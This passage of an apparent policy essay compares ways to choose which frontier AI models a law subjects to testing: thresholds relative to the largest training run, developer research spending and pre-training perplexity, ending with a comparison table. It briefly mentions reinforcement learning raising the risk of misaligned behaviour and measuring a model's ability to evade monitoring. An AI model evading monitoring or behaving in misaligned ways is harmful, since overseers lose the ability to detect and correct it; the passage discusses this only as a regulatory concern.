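A relative threshold covers any model whose training compute is within some distance of the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could check the largest run at the start of a three-month period and cover every model in that period that used at least a tenth as much compute. Their median forecast is that a relative threshold would cover 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35.

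| Distance from the largest run | New models a year, median forecast for 2025–2028 |
|---|---|
| Within a factor of about 3 | 6–8 |
| Within a factor of 10 | 14–16 |
| Within a factor of about 32 | 20–24 |

A threshold that captured a steady number of models would help an agency plan its staffing. It would also fit the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, which already changes as the leading models advance.

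The relative rule works badly for laws against fixed harms. If the largest run takes 10^27 FLOP, the cutoff is a tenth of that, 10^26, and the rule misses the same efficient Claude models that the American laws miss now. If a developer then trains a model with 10^28 FLOP, the cutoff rises to 10^27. A new model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would no longer be covered, although it could do exactly as much harm as one released the month before.

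The leader could therefore exempt its competitors, and its own smaller models, with one enormous training run. Few companies would spend that much just to get the exemption, but one that was already planning the run would get it anyway. Developers also keep secret how much compute they use, so smaller ones could not calculate the cutoff. They would know it before training only if the regulator collected the leader's figure, published the cutoff and held it fixed long enough for them to plan around it.

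### The developer's size or research spending

A law could instead select companies and then require each to test its models. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework partly do this already by looking at revenue and research spending. A proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, has a longer list of measures:

- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business;
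- more than $1 billion raised for AI development;
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development;
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products;
- training compute above 10^26 FLOP, or an adjusted figure set by a commission;
- more than 500 employees working on AI.

It also requires that the company develop or control systems with frontier capabilities, which would exclude a large business that only uses AI.

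Research spending is the most useful of these measures because it rises with experiments and synthetic data, which a developer needs even if none of its training runs is large.

A company knows last year's spending before it starts training, and auditors can check it. A company could still stay under a spending threshold by booking research as product development, dividing it among affiliates (unless the law counts them together, as California's revenue test does), or renting computing power through a partner at an artificially low price. But having a small budget works better than any of these methods, and a small budget may be enough for a small team to distil a leading model.

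A company's spending also doesn't show which of its models need testing. Better information about how developers use their compute would help. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes publishing how it allocates compute, how much of its research AI performs, and how well people oversee its AI agents. It also plans to give outside evaluators access to the underlying data. If most of a developer's compute went into reinforcement learning for one small model, a regulator would have good reason to examine that model first.

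### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. During pre-training, a model gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and

perplexity = e^loss

If a model always gave the right token a probability of one in four, its perplexity would be 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely options. A model that predicts text better has a lower perplexity.

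In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures back to GPT-3.5. According to Kaplan's summary, Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki meant this to slow development. A legislator could use a loss limit more modestly, to set when testing begins.

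Loss is attractive because it reflects efficient methods as well as raw compute. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) says it has also remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it "directionally much better than just compute", because much of the recent progress came from using compute more efficiently.

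Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own figures and described three drawbacks. First, loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, as the scores of GPT-4.5 and o3 showed. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the other two. Developers could change their training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model, with almost no downside. A limit on pre-training would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of environments for such training and some evidence that flawed environments contributed to recent incidents.

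In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov found that the scores of open reasoning models at a given perplexity rose about half as fast on Epoch AI's capability index as those of the best open models, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 75%. A fixed perplexity threshold would therefore drift too, since models just outside it would gain about as much ability in two years as the open frontier gains in one. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, whose developers may spend more on later training.

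Gaming is the more serious problem for a legal threshold. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that can never produce the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones might involve a new way of dividing text into tokens or a training goal other than predicting the next token, and it may be unclear whether the developer chose them to evade the rule.

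The three think competent auditors could read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to bring out hidden ability. They also expect that a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of texts for comparing companies, which would address Pachocki's own worry about comparability. They support his proposal despite its gaps. Their other main objection is that companies would save up better methods while the limit was in force, then advance very quickly once it ended. This objection applies much more to a limit than to a trigger for testing, because a developer that only has to test its model can keep using its best methods.

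A developer can forecast loss before training more reliably than particular skills, because scaling laws for loss are well established. But the forecast comes from the developer's own small runs, and outsiders cannot check it against a rental bill as they can with compute. The developer can measure the final loss only when pre-training ends. That is still earlier than a test of the finished model, so perplexity, which is calculated from loss, could help a regulator decide before development is finished whether a model below the compute threshold deserves attention.

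Kaplan's alternatives become available even later. He would track loss together with the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Because these measures are closer to the dangers that worry regulators, they require the tests that a first screen is supposed to reserve for selected models.

| First screen | Known before training? | Hard to game? | Main models it misses |
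|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed training compute | Yes | Mostly | Those trained with efficient methods |
| Effective compute, one figure for the field | Yes, if published in advance | Mostly | Those from unusually efficient developers |
| Effective compute, a figure for each developer | Partly | No | Those whose developers understate their efficiency |
| Relative to the largest run | Only if the regulator fixes the cutoff | Partly | Dangerous models far behind the largest run |
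| Research spending | Yes | Mostly | Those from small developers |
| Perplexity | As a forecast | No, without auditors | Those improved after pre-training |

Compute and research spending do best on both tests, and they miss different models. A law could therefore trigger scrutiny when a developer crosses a threshold for either one, for example 10^25 operations for a model or $1 billion a year in research spending. Anthropic's framework requires both a large training run and a large budget or revenue, which exempts more companies but misses a rich laboratory whose models all stay below the compute threshold. Requiring only one of the two would cover that laboratory, but it would also cover Sacks's start-up, which would then need the easy rebuttal.
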